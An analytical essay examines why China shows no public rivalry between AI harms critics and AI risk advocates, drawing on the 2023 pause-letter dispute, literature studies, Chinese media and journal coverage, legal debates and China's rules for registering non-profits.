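# Why China lacks a public rivalry between AI harms critics and AI risk advocates

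## What is the rivalry that China is said to lack?

The rivalry consists of open, repeated criticism between two recognisable camps of people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). AI harms critics care most about damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and fraud. AI risk advocates care most about catastrophe from more advanced systems, including the loss of human control over them and, in the extreme case, human extinction. In the United States and Britain, the two groups have criticised each other in public for years, and each has told politicians and journalists that the other's priorities do damage. People in China voice both concerns, but no comparable feud is visible there.

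### One letter and its reply

Most of the two camps' complaints about each other appear in a single exchange from March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop voluntarily, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and called for audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. Almost 32,000 people have signed it.

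The letter's first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of very large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four published a critical reply, which Fox Business quoted at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had made first, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted attention on the companies, which they said were exploiting workers and gathering power now, rather than on what a "powerful digital mind" might do later. In its summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote that harms follow from the acts of people and corporations,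 and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour practices. The four also criticised the philosophy of the institute behind the letter, calling it a "longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes. Longtermism is roughly the view that people in the far future should count as much as people alive today.

Mitchell then said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter served the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing a paper only claims its authors' support for the sentence that cites it. Meanwhile, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff had listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among their own concerns and written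 that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

So the two sides wanted many of the same rules. They fought over which danger should take priority and who gains when people talk about it.

That suspicion hardened in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported, including Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics noticed that people warning of extinction were also building AI. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender responded in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which cites wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software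 and discrimination in housing and health care, and accuses corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

### What each side has right

The harms critics can point to victims. They argue that predictions of catastrophe rest on assumptions about what the technology can do, that attention is scarce, and that companies profit from the fear because it makes their products seem impressive. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects these complaints along with harsher ones, including the claim that risk advocates come from a narrow, privileged group who are least likely to suffer from a biased algorithm.

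The risk advocates reply that capabilities grow faster than anyone predicts and that nobody knows how to make sure a very capable system pursues goals compatible with human ones. If that is right, a programme that deals only with today's harms leaves the largest harm unaddressed. They also say that the critics tend to offer insults instead of arguments, and the examples that Bristow and colleagues gather ("fetish", "pseudo-religious", "spicy autocorrect") give this complaint some support. Engineers also complain that calls for justice or inclusivity can be hard to turn into anything that a person building a model could do.

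Bristow and colleagues find two real disagreements behind the rivalry. The camps assign very different probabilities to AI escaping control, and they weigh interests differently. Risk advocates consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, while harms critics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Neither disagreement is enough to cause hostility. Someone could think extinction unlikely and still wish well to the people working to prevent it. Hostility requires a further premise, which the camps also dispute, that money, attention or legislation devoted to one concern is taken from the other.

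### How wide the gap is now

Since late 2025, several teams have measured the distance between the two research literatures. They mostly call the literatures "safety" and "ethics", which fit the two camps only loosely.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who writes with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real, though some of the paper's language overstates it. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths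 between the fields, but random labels give 52.9%, so the figure is weak evidence that the connection is fragile. By the paper's keyword count, half of the authors with at least two papers have worked with the vocabulary of both fields.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked directly for hostility between the two fields, which can be distant without being hostile. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from laboratory websites, and used a language model to score how far each one engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. They checked 272 of the scores by hand. They found no real engagement in 95.4% of the papers. They classed only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", an active effort to discredit the other side, and 26 of those came from ethics.

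Fewer than one paper in a hundred takes part in the feud, even in the literature where it is supposed to be happening. This is the most useful of the figures for understanding China. Finding no quarrel in Chinese journals alone would be weak evidence that none exists, because the same method nearly misses the American one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the fighting on social media, at conferences, in preprints, in the press and in public wagers between researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their collection may miss what people post online.

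The balance between the fields has also shifted. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics by 1,282 papers to 1,213. They also report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, against 78% of ethics papers, though part of that gap comes from their coding, which does not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Their figures do not support the charge that safety distracts from ethics, because ethics kept its share, between 5% and 7% of all papers, while safety grew. Safety may well have crowded out ethics in grants or in ministers' attention, which these figures do not measure. *Whose Safety?* is itself part of the rivalry, since it traces much of the safety movement's ancestry to eugenics, and its publication in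 November 2026 shows that the dispute has continued.

Still, the rivalry shows signs of easing. In 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, said at the time that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns alongside labour unions, faith groups and progressive organisations, as Hardin announced on its behalf in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). But Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 93 researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, still described the field as having "two dominant yet divisive camps". Fewer than one in ten of those researchers worked outside North America and Europe.

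### What kept the quarrel going

This disagreement could have stayed among academics, but several features of the American and British setting helped make it public and keep it public.

Each camp has its own organisations, which don't answer to any ministry. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety can publish a warning whenever they like, and DAIR can publish a rebuttal the same week. Other groups then join in. For example, the research institute Data & Society, in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, directed readers to the reply by its "friends at DAIR" and demanded rules to protect people from AI systems now.

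The camps also have different funders. The Musk Foundation, for example, is a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Roytburg and Miller argue that separate funding streams, conferences and university departments sustain the divide. It is less clear how much the funding matters. *Measuring the Machine* treats it as one cause among others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding and lobbying may be the main drivers of open confrontation, but they did not study them.

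Separate venues probably also contribute to the rivalry, because people who seldom share a panel or a review committee have less to lose by being rude about each other. Harms critics have conferences devoted to fairness and accountability, while risk advocates publish through laboratories and argue on forums such as LessWrong. Silva and Oduro found that 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

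Both camps also wanted to influence governments, which were deciding what to do about AI and would listen to outsiders. Each had reason to fear that the other would persuade them first. The Future of Life Institute wanted a moratorium. Data & Society wanted the government to give force to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House had published in October 2022. Company executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless.

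Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction brings in readers and revenue, and that journalists and social media make the conflict look larger than it is. A Reuters story about experts disowning a letter reaches more people than one about experts agreeing on watermarks.

China can be compared with the United States on five conditions that may help explain the rivalry: independent organisations on both sides, separate funding, separate venues, governments that outsiders can lobby, and media that reward conflict. None is a proven cause. Most of the evidence is American, and nobody has tested whether the rivalry fades when one condition is removed. China also differs from the United States on several of them at once, so it is hard to attribute the lack of a rivalry there to any single one.

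### Three ways to have no rivalry

"China has no such rivalry" sounds like one claim, but it could be true in three quite different ways.

Perhaps few people in China organise around the present harms of AI. Victims may complain, reporters may write and scholars may publish, without an organisation like DAIR to turn these efforts into a campaign. If so, we need to find out what stops such organisations from forming or speaking out.

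The rivalry may be missing because China has few AI risk advocates. In that case, rules that hold back consumer or labour campaigners would not explain its absence. The reason might instead be a shortage of donors or recruits, or that few people believe AI could escape control.

Another possibility is that both groups exist in China but leave each other alone. We would then need to explain their behavior, which we can't do by counting their members. The two groups might share employers, fear the consequences of a public dispute, have no say over the agenda and so nothing to fight over, or think that both problems deserve work.

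Loose arguments often confuse these questions. A shortage of philanthropic money could explain why there are few risk advocates, but not why two well-staffed camps would stay polite. The answer may also vary by institution. For example, harms critics could be scarce in campaigning groups but plentiful in law faculties.

### Anquan and lunli

Counting camps in China is difficult partly because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, complains that computer scientists in China therefore use one term for both freedom from unintended harm and defence against an attacker, and proposes that scholars keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security. The ambiguity also makes anquan hard to translate into English. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, renders it as "Safety/Security". "Ethics" has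 its own word, lunli (伦理), which is used in official phrases such as "science and technology ethics".

The term anquan covers even more in official documents. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners of guidance that Chinese authorities issued in 2024, lists bias, poor interpretability, attacks on models and an "ethical" domain of risk under anquan. The list includes some subjects that concern American harms critics and some that concern American risk advocates.

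Analysts disagree about whether official anquan also covers catastrophe. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sees "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking, and cites a pledge on AI anquan that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, considers this wishful thinking. He points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to those standards. An article in The Strategist, the website of an Australian security think tank, also argues that Beijing's definition puts the security of the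 regime above human wellbeing.

Yet official documents now discuss catastrophic risks too. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of the governance framework, from September 2025, keeps the Party's concern with information content but adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The paper describes Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk as growing more concrete.

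The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different kinds of document. A company cannot legally launch a model without passing Colville's standards, while the framework is only guidance. This suggests that anquan now includes catastrophe in official guidance, but what developers must prove is mostly about content. Even the term "loss of control" has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

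This makes camps harder to name. "The anquan people" could be engineers who worry about losing control of a model, officials who worry that it will give forbidden answers, or specialists who keep out hackers. An editor in Beijing reporting a split between "safety" and "ethics" would have no label that refers to only one side.

But people who share a word can still quarrel. English-speaking researchers share "alignment", and Roytburg and Miller find them divided over what it ought to mean. Silva and Oduro's complaint is largely about who gets to define "safety". Harms critics and risk advocates in China could also find the words to attack each other if they wanted to, since Chinese speakers can use lunli for the other side of such an argument, and specialists like Zhao split anquan in two when the single word causes them trouble.

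## Is the disagreement absent in China, or only kept out of public view?

Chinese writers do disagree about AI risk in public, sometimes rudely. In 2019 a law professor accused colleagues who wrote about destructive AI of wasting academic resources. In 2025 users of Zhihu, a large question-and-answer website, dismissed an American forecast of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) as half science fiction. Two lasting camps are much harder to find. Perhaps nobody has formed them, or perhaps people who resent each other's priorities keep their resentment private. The media, academic journals and experts' speeches offer some evidence, but a quarrel could go unnoticed in any of them.

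### What Chinese media leave out

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, collected mainland Chinese coverage of four Western essays to see how ideas about advanced AI reach Chinese readers (*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, 2026). In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, narrates a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts the Chinese Communist Party among the dangers.

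Duff analysed 61 sources, including financial news sites, Zhihu threads and public accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each had more than 20 sources, "Situational Awareness" had 13 and "Superintelligence Strategy" had six. Most of the sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff says little about how he searched for them and doesn't explain how he classified them, so another researcher would struggle to repeat the count.

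Duff found that 85% had a neutral framing, meaning the writer took no position on the essay. About nine did take a position, but he doesn't report which way they leaned. His description of the coverage as sympathetic therefore rests more on its tone than on that figure. For example, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he is a prominent advocate of American limits on chip exports to China.

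The sources tend to leave out geopolitics. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mention it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology". A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the CCP as a threat.

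Duff attributes the omissions mainly to self-censorship, which means leaving something out to avoid punishment or lost opportunity, without being ordered to. He thinks a state instruction is unlikely because anyone in mainland China can apparently open the original essays, and some Chinese writers discuss the awkward parts. He adds that readers may care more about technology than about geopolitics.

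The Wall Street News translation is the best evidence for self-censorship, because it leaves out the geopolitics but keeps everything else, so the omission wasn't for lack of space. A brief summary that skips geopolitics is much weaker evidence, so we can't count the 57% of sources that never mention the competition as self-censored. The gap between the essays is ambiguous too, because the plot of "AI 2027" is a race, which is hard to leave out of any summary.

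*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study on the forum LessWrong, examined nine Chinese items, mostly from the first days after the AI 2027 forecast appeared in April 2025. It also judged self-censorship likely, but could not tell whether writers, editors, publishers or officials had made the cuts. Some writers found ways to discuss sensitive material. One blogger, who may live abroad, called China "East Big" (东大). Another retold the plot, including the parts about Taiwan, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", which had 24 views after about two weeks.

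In both studies, Chinese writers were much more careful about the Party and rivalry with America than about catastrophe. AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" left out every reference to China but still ended with humans having only months to keep control of their future. In one possible exception, a user of the video site Bilibili uploaded only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview about the forecast, stopping before the discussion of misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend). But the missing part also included a section on the race with China, and the uploader may just have wanted a shorter video.

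Neither study could have found two camps, because both teams selected items for discussing writing on advanced AI. A Beijing reporter who covers the algorithms that rush delivery riders, and thinks superintelligence is a silly subject, would probably not appear in either sample. Writers in any country also seldom take sides when they summarise a foreign essay. Nobody seems to have counted how American outlets framed the same four essays, so there is nothing to compare the 85% with.

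Readers were blunter than editors. The LessWrong study describes a Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" with at least 36 answers and more than 155,000 views. One user, Hu Yiming, questioned the forecast's assumptions about how hard it is to align AI with human goals and warned against developing powerful AI in secret. Others thought "AI 2027" was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain.

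Like the American harms critics, these users asked who gains from talk of catastrophe, but they suspected people in Washington or around OpenAI rather than Chinese researchers. In the study's account of the thread, nobody complains that the forecast draws attention away from people AI already hurts.

### What the journals discuss

Scholars have more room to argue in a journal than a blogger has in a news summary. For *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku in Finland searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese scholarship, for the single phrase "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理). The search covered 2011 to 2020 and only journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. It returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu dropped 66 and coded the remaining 262 line by line for the issues, scandals and remedies they raised.

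Privacy had 99 entries, equality 95, threats to human agency 88, responsibility 58, security 50 and unemployment 41. The agency category covers the more futuristic questions, such as whether an AI could be a moral agent and what would happen if machines began to escape human control. Large numbers of Chinese scholars were thus writing about present harms and about the far future, in the same journals and mostly in the same year.

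The present harms that Chinese authors discuss differ somewhat from the American ones. Under the heading of equality, the most common complaint was "big data backstabbing" (大数据杀熟), which means charging customers different prices based on their data. Authors also wrote about the digital divide and the power of technology monopolies. They mentioned racist, sexist or ageist algorithms as examples but rarely analysed them. Nearly half of the security entries concerned national security.

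Zhu also counted the companies that authors used as examples of unethical AI, and most were foreign. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, against eight for ByteDance, seven for the dating company Momo and five for Baidu. Zhu suggests that authors may leave out domestic scandals to avoid controversy, or that journals may filter out articles that discuss them, but did not test either explanation.

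Zhu's figures suggest that fame explains a good part of the imbalance between foreign and Chinese examples, though not all of it. Three famous systems account for many of the foreign examples: AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program (28); Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced discriminatory replies (19); and Sophia, a humanoid robot by Hanson Robotics that received Saudi citizenship (15). Writers could choose these for their fame, without any political reason. With these systems included, examples from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Hanson and Amazon outnumber those from the three Chinese companies by almost six to one. Without them, the ratio falls to just under three to one.

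It is more telling that Zhu found very little discussion of AI that the government had introduced, such as facial recognition for surveillance and the social credit systems. A lack of fame can't explain that gap, because these are among the best-known uses of AI in the world. Authors could also have drawn on Chinese cases, including the country's first lawsuit over facial recognition.

The foreign examples probably do reflect some caution, but only about naming Chinese companies. Scholars freely condemned "big data backstabbing", which happens on Chinese shopping sites, without naming the companies involved. They also asked for binding laws (69 entries) more often than for ethical principles (52), and most of those who wanted clearer accountability wanted AI companies to carry more of it.

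The habit seems to have continued after Zhu's sample ends, two years before ChatGPT. In *AI 时代的数智治理*, an essay on how to govern AI, Chen Yun (2026) names Amazon, Google and Uber when describing how platforms exploit the people who depend on them. But when discussing the Chinese customer-service workers who have lost their jobs to chatbots since 2024, Chen blames only unnamed "e-commerce platforms". One essay can't establish a trend, and Chen does name Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, among businessmen who play down the effects of an ageing workforce.

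Zhu sorted the authors into a group with short-term concerns about existing systems and a group with long-term concerns about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) or superintelligence. Zhu reports no fight between the two groups, although they could have been the two camps. The sharp disagreement was within the long-term group, where some authors wanted humans to stay at the centre of ethics and others did not. Song Bing, for instance, argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all have roots that do not put humans first, which would make Chinese people less afraid of AI as a moral agent.

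The lack of open conflict in Zhu's sample is weak evidence that there is none. At the rate Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in the American-led literature, only two or three of the 262 articles would contain open confrontation, and Zhu was not looking for it. The search phrase also included lunli, so it could easily have missed scholars who write about anquan instead. Zhu concedes that it may have missed articles on "governance". Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, so the review would have captured little of the engineers' side of any dispute with ethicists.

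### A quarrel among lawyers

The harshest attack comes from criminal law. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), Liu Yanhong, a professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, accuses legal scholars of anti-intellectualism about AI. Liu was responding to a surge in papers by criminal lawyers after the government published its national AI plan in 2017. Many of these papers were about whether an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime.

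In Liu Yanhong's view, much of this work was not about AI. Scholars had built theories on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, though the robot involved was an ordinary automated machine that could not think. Others had treated theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI era, though China has had cash machines since 1987.

Liu Yanhong then turns to colleagues who predicted that AI with a will of its own would appear, that it might replace humanity or strike a destructive blow, and that criminal law should prepare for it. Liu calls such fears phantoms made of countless assumptions, and the questions they raise "pseudo-problems" that mainly fill journal pages. If lawyers must prepare for everything they can imagine, Liu asks, should they also write rules for aliens and Iron Man? Liu argues that legal scholars have not yet worked out how to hold people responsible for wrongdoing,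 so endless talk about the legal standing of robots wastes academic resources. Liu also suspects that these colleagues may be chasing citations and status.

Much of this resembles the American harms critics' case. Liu Yanhong notes that algorithmic discrimination has appeared in many fields, and warns that AI in the courts could reflect the prejudices of its designers and the interests of companies.

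But Liu Yanhong also argues in the article that today's AI barely challenges existing law, a view that an American harms critic would find complacent. Liu is defending legal doctrine and hardly mentions victims of AI. Liu's opponents don't quite match the American risk advocates either, since many of them were asking how to punish a machine rather than how to stop it.

Those opponents kept publishing. Liu Xianquan, in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, an essay in Japanese translation, calls weak AI "today" and strong AI, meaning AI with a mind of its own, "tomorrow". Ye Liangfang, in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, describes two opposed schools on whether AI can be criminally responsible, and sides with those who deny it because Ye thinks nobody can build a machine with a human mind. In 2024, five years after Liu Yanhong's attack, *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* still argued that lacking a brain or life does not by itself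 rule out criminal responsibility for systems like ChatGPT. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, reports that research on law and digital technology is still often accused of anti-intellectualism and of dealing in hypotheticals.

The dispute is open, has gone on for years and has recognisable sides, but it falls short of a public rivalry in other ways. Liu Yanhong says that the other side's priorities do damage. Liu Xianquan and the 2024 article defend a thesis about machines, and there is little sign that this side thinks its critics are harming anyone. Liu Yanhong also refers to most targets only as "some scholars". The argument is confined to one discipline, and neither side seems to have an organisation behind it.

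In a 2019 article in a mainland law journal, Liu Yanhong mocked scholars for rushing after a topic that the state had just promoted. The article was part of a major project of the National Social Science Fund, a state body. Such criticism was evidently possible, so if Chinese scholars who dislike talk of catastrophe don't say so, they are not obeying a general ban on criticising it.

### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

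Other scholars have made milder versions of the same complaint. *人工智能批判的話語悖論* ("The Discursive Paradox of AI Criticism"), in a journal from Hong Kong Baptist University, comes close to what DAIR told the signatories of the pause letter. It argues that critics reduce the problems of AI to a relationship between humans and machines and so miss how the technology changes relations between people, which could mislead lawmakers. It asks why a killing by a robot should cause more panic than a murder by a human being. The philosopher Xu Yingjin, in *阐释的偏差*, blames science-fiction films for giving the public needless hopes and fears about AI. Both works criticise how people talk about AI, without singling out a group that warns of extinction.

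The nearest thing to a reply is Yang Qingfeng's *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), published in Social Sciences in China, one of the country's leading journals. Yang, a professor at Fudan University, complains that people treat superintelligence as science fiction, media hype or needless worry, like that of the man of Qi in the Chinese idiom who feared that the sky would fall. Yang writes that very few scholars take up the subject, and names Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom, who both work in the West, as examples of those who do. Yang argues that superintelligence is a real object for philosophy and that thinking about it helps to cure short-sightedness.

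American risk advocates also call their critics short-sighted, but Yang doesn't suggest that work on discrimination or fraud takes anything away from work on superintelligence, and credits existing law with taking AI's possible risks seriously. Yang considers that superintelligence could end human life, but also imagines a kind of contract between people and machines, and suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence as unconditionally as Abraham trusted God.

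Yang's claim that hardly anyone discusses superintelligence also seems hard to reconcile with Zhu's 88 entries on human agency. But Zhu's category is broader than superintelligence and includes the criminal lawyers' questions about whether an AI can be responsible for anything.

Some authors see no need to choose between near and distant dangers. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discusses both in an essay that Jeffrey Ding translated and summarised for the newsletter ChinAI. Ding's summary, *The Bostrom of China?*, lists four near-term worries, which are a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. The essay then treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Zhao wants enough energy for humans and machines not to compete over it, a device that destroys any AI system that tries to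 rewrite its own program, and a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven" (tianxia). Discrimination and surveillance are not among the four near-term worries, so the essay does not unite the two American camps, even though it covers both near and distant dangers.

Chen Yun comes closer to doing that. Chen's essay covers lost jobs, privacy, biased algorithms, AI's energy use, and the chance that AI escapes human control. It also describes a fierce conflict, but places it in Silicon Valley, between "effective accelerationists" and supporters of what Chen calls "superalignment". The accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible and oppose regulation, while the supporters of superalignment want proof that a very powerful system will share human values before anyone builds it. Chen's main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive,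 Sam Altman, who soon returned.

Chen's essay puts people who worry about workers and people who worry about extinction on the same side, against those who want no limits on AI. It ends with a "humanist manifesto" that rejects both technological utopia and doomsday. If many Chinese academics divide the field this way, they would have little reason to start an American-style feud, but we can't tell from one essay how many do.

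Those who want fewer limits on AI also treat worries about AI harms and AI risk as one. In *中國人工智能立法*, published in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, Zhejiang University law professor Sun Xiaoxia (2026) argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's AI legislation. Sun lists discrimination, privacy, unclear liability, lost jobs and loss of control, and objects that people imagine all of them arriving together. Several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them is alone, so a regulator who assumes the whole set will regulate too much. Sun would rather match the rules to what a system can do, how well it can judge, and the task it performs.

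Sun Xiaoxia's point about probability is correct but only weakly supports the argument. A government can want rules against both discrimination and loss of control without believing that both will happen at once. Sun never suggests that anxiety about extinction crowds out anxiety about discrimination, or the reverse, because the essay objects to both when they drive the law. Other lawyers are also arguing about legislation. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, calls it a matter of theoretical dispute and thinks a single AI law is premature. Open disagreement about how much to regulate is evidently acceptable in Chinese law journals.

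### How to read what experts say in public

What people publish may differ from what they tell friends. In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren writes that shrewd experts generally don't voice beliefs that conflict with the Party's guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not he agrees with it. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom in their own fields, so what they say then is some indication of what they think.

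Elmgren warns that some experts may talk about AI safety largely to join an international class of far-sighted scientists, which is more likely when their interest is recent or shallow. But Elmgren does not believe the statements are made to impress foreigners. Most of those in the post are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

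Under these rules, a scholar who ranks loss of control above fraud, or fraud above loss of control, should be fairly safe. Official guidance on AI anquan now includes both dangers, and the leadership has not obviously placed one above the other. A scholar who blames the party-state for surveillance is much less safe. So if fear quiets one group more than the other, it is probably the harms critics, who lose one of their best subjects. Zhu's finding that authors rarely discussed government systems is consistent with this. Such self-censorship would make the harms critics look fewer and milder than they are, but it would not give them any particular reason to quarrel with the risk advocates.

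Elmgren's post covers three senior scientists who between them have warned about superintelligence and about present problems such as bias and deepfakes. Elmgren finds their views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as though nobody had tested them in the hard debate common on LessWrong. This may mean that Chinese experts seldom challenge one another on the subject, but it is one reader's impression of three people, and it could equally mean that colleagues are polite to senior men.

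### What would prove a hidden feud

Duff, Zhu and Elmgren all worked from public material. None of them reports interviews in which Chinese researchers say what they think of each other, or describes a closed meeting. So there is almost no evidence for or against private hostility.

Interviews would be the most direct way to find evidence of a hidden feud. It would be good evidence if several researchers from each group, speaking separately and anonymously, described the same resentment and explained why they kept it quiet. One resentful researcher would not be enough, because every field has some. Records of decisions would also help, such as referee reports or funding committee minutes in which people opposed a project on extinction because it took money from work on present harms. So would saved copies of deleted posts, if they contained attacks by one group on the other and we could tell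 who had deleted them and why. Zhu mentions a censored article by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, but the passage Zhu quotes is about how unwelcome social critics have become in general, not about a dispute over AI.

The same interviews could also provide evidence against a hidden feud, if researchers turn out to be indifferent to the other group or unaware that it exists.

The lack of a public rivalry in China doesn't show whether harms critics and risk advocates there disagree. We would see no rivalry if they despised each other but were afraid to argue in public, if they got along, or if one of the groups barely existed.

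Self-censorship in China is incomplete, which is a modest reason to doubt that a large feud is hidden. Most of the media sources in Duff's study avoided competition with the United States, but 43% mentioned it, and a few writers discussed the most sensitive parts of "AI 2027" under a nickname or the label of science fiction. If researchers were suppressing a bitter dispute about which dangers matter, some of it should have appeared on personal blogs or in Zhihu threads. The Zhihu users who attacked "AI 2027" spoke freely, but they complained about China's image, shaky forecasting and American motives. However, this evidence comes from a few dozen answers to one question about one foreign forecast. Someone would have to search the same parts of the Chinese internet for arguments about workers, fraud and surveillance before the lack of a visible dispute could count for much.

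## Do limits on independent organisations explain it?

The researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023 had an organisation, DAIR, to spread their reply. Anyone setting up a similar organisation in China would first have to find an official body willing to sponsor it. That obstacle explains much of why China has so few organised AI harms critics. It explains much less about why individual scholars, who can write an article without founding an organisation, don't attack each other over which dangers matter.

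### Two approvals

The founders would first choose a legal form: a membership-based social association, a social service organisation or a foundation. They would then need two approvals, a system that the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) calls "dual registration". A supervisory unit, usually a government department working in the same field, must agree to sponsor and oversee the group. Only then can the founders apply to the Ministry of Civil Affairs or one of its local bureaus, which has wide discretion to refuse. The group must also accept supervision by the Communist Party.

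For an AI harms group, the sponsor's approval would probably be the harder one to get. The obvious candidates are the departments that promote or regulate AI, and they would be responsible for a group whose purpose is to criticise AI. ICNL also lists fields that officials informally keep closed, including advocacy, labour, gender and sexuality, religion and the affairs of ethnic minorities. Much of American harms critics' work is advocacy, and much of it concerns workers, women and minorities.

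In August 2018 the ministry published a draft regulation that would have let four kinds of group register without a supervisory unit. Nearly seven years later the government still hadn't adopted it, and ICNL thinks later policy documents suggest a political preference for more control.

The Charity Law, in force since September 2016, made it easier for groups that had already registered to raise money inside China and improved the tax treatment of donations. An amended version took effect on 5 September 2024, but ICNL still lists dual registration as a barrier for every kind of non-profit. Unregistered groups find it increasingly hard to raise money from anyone.

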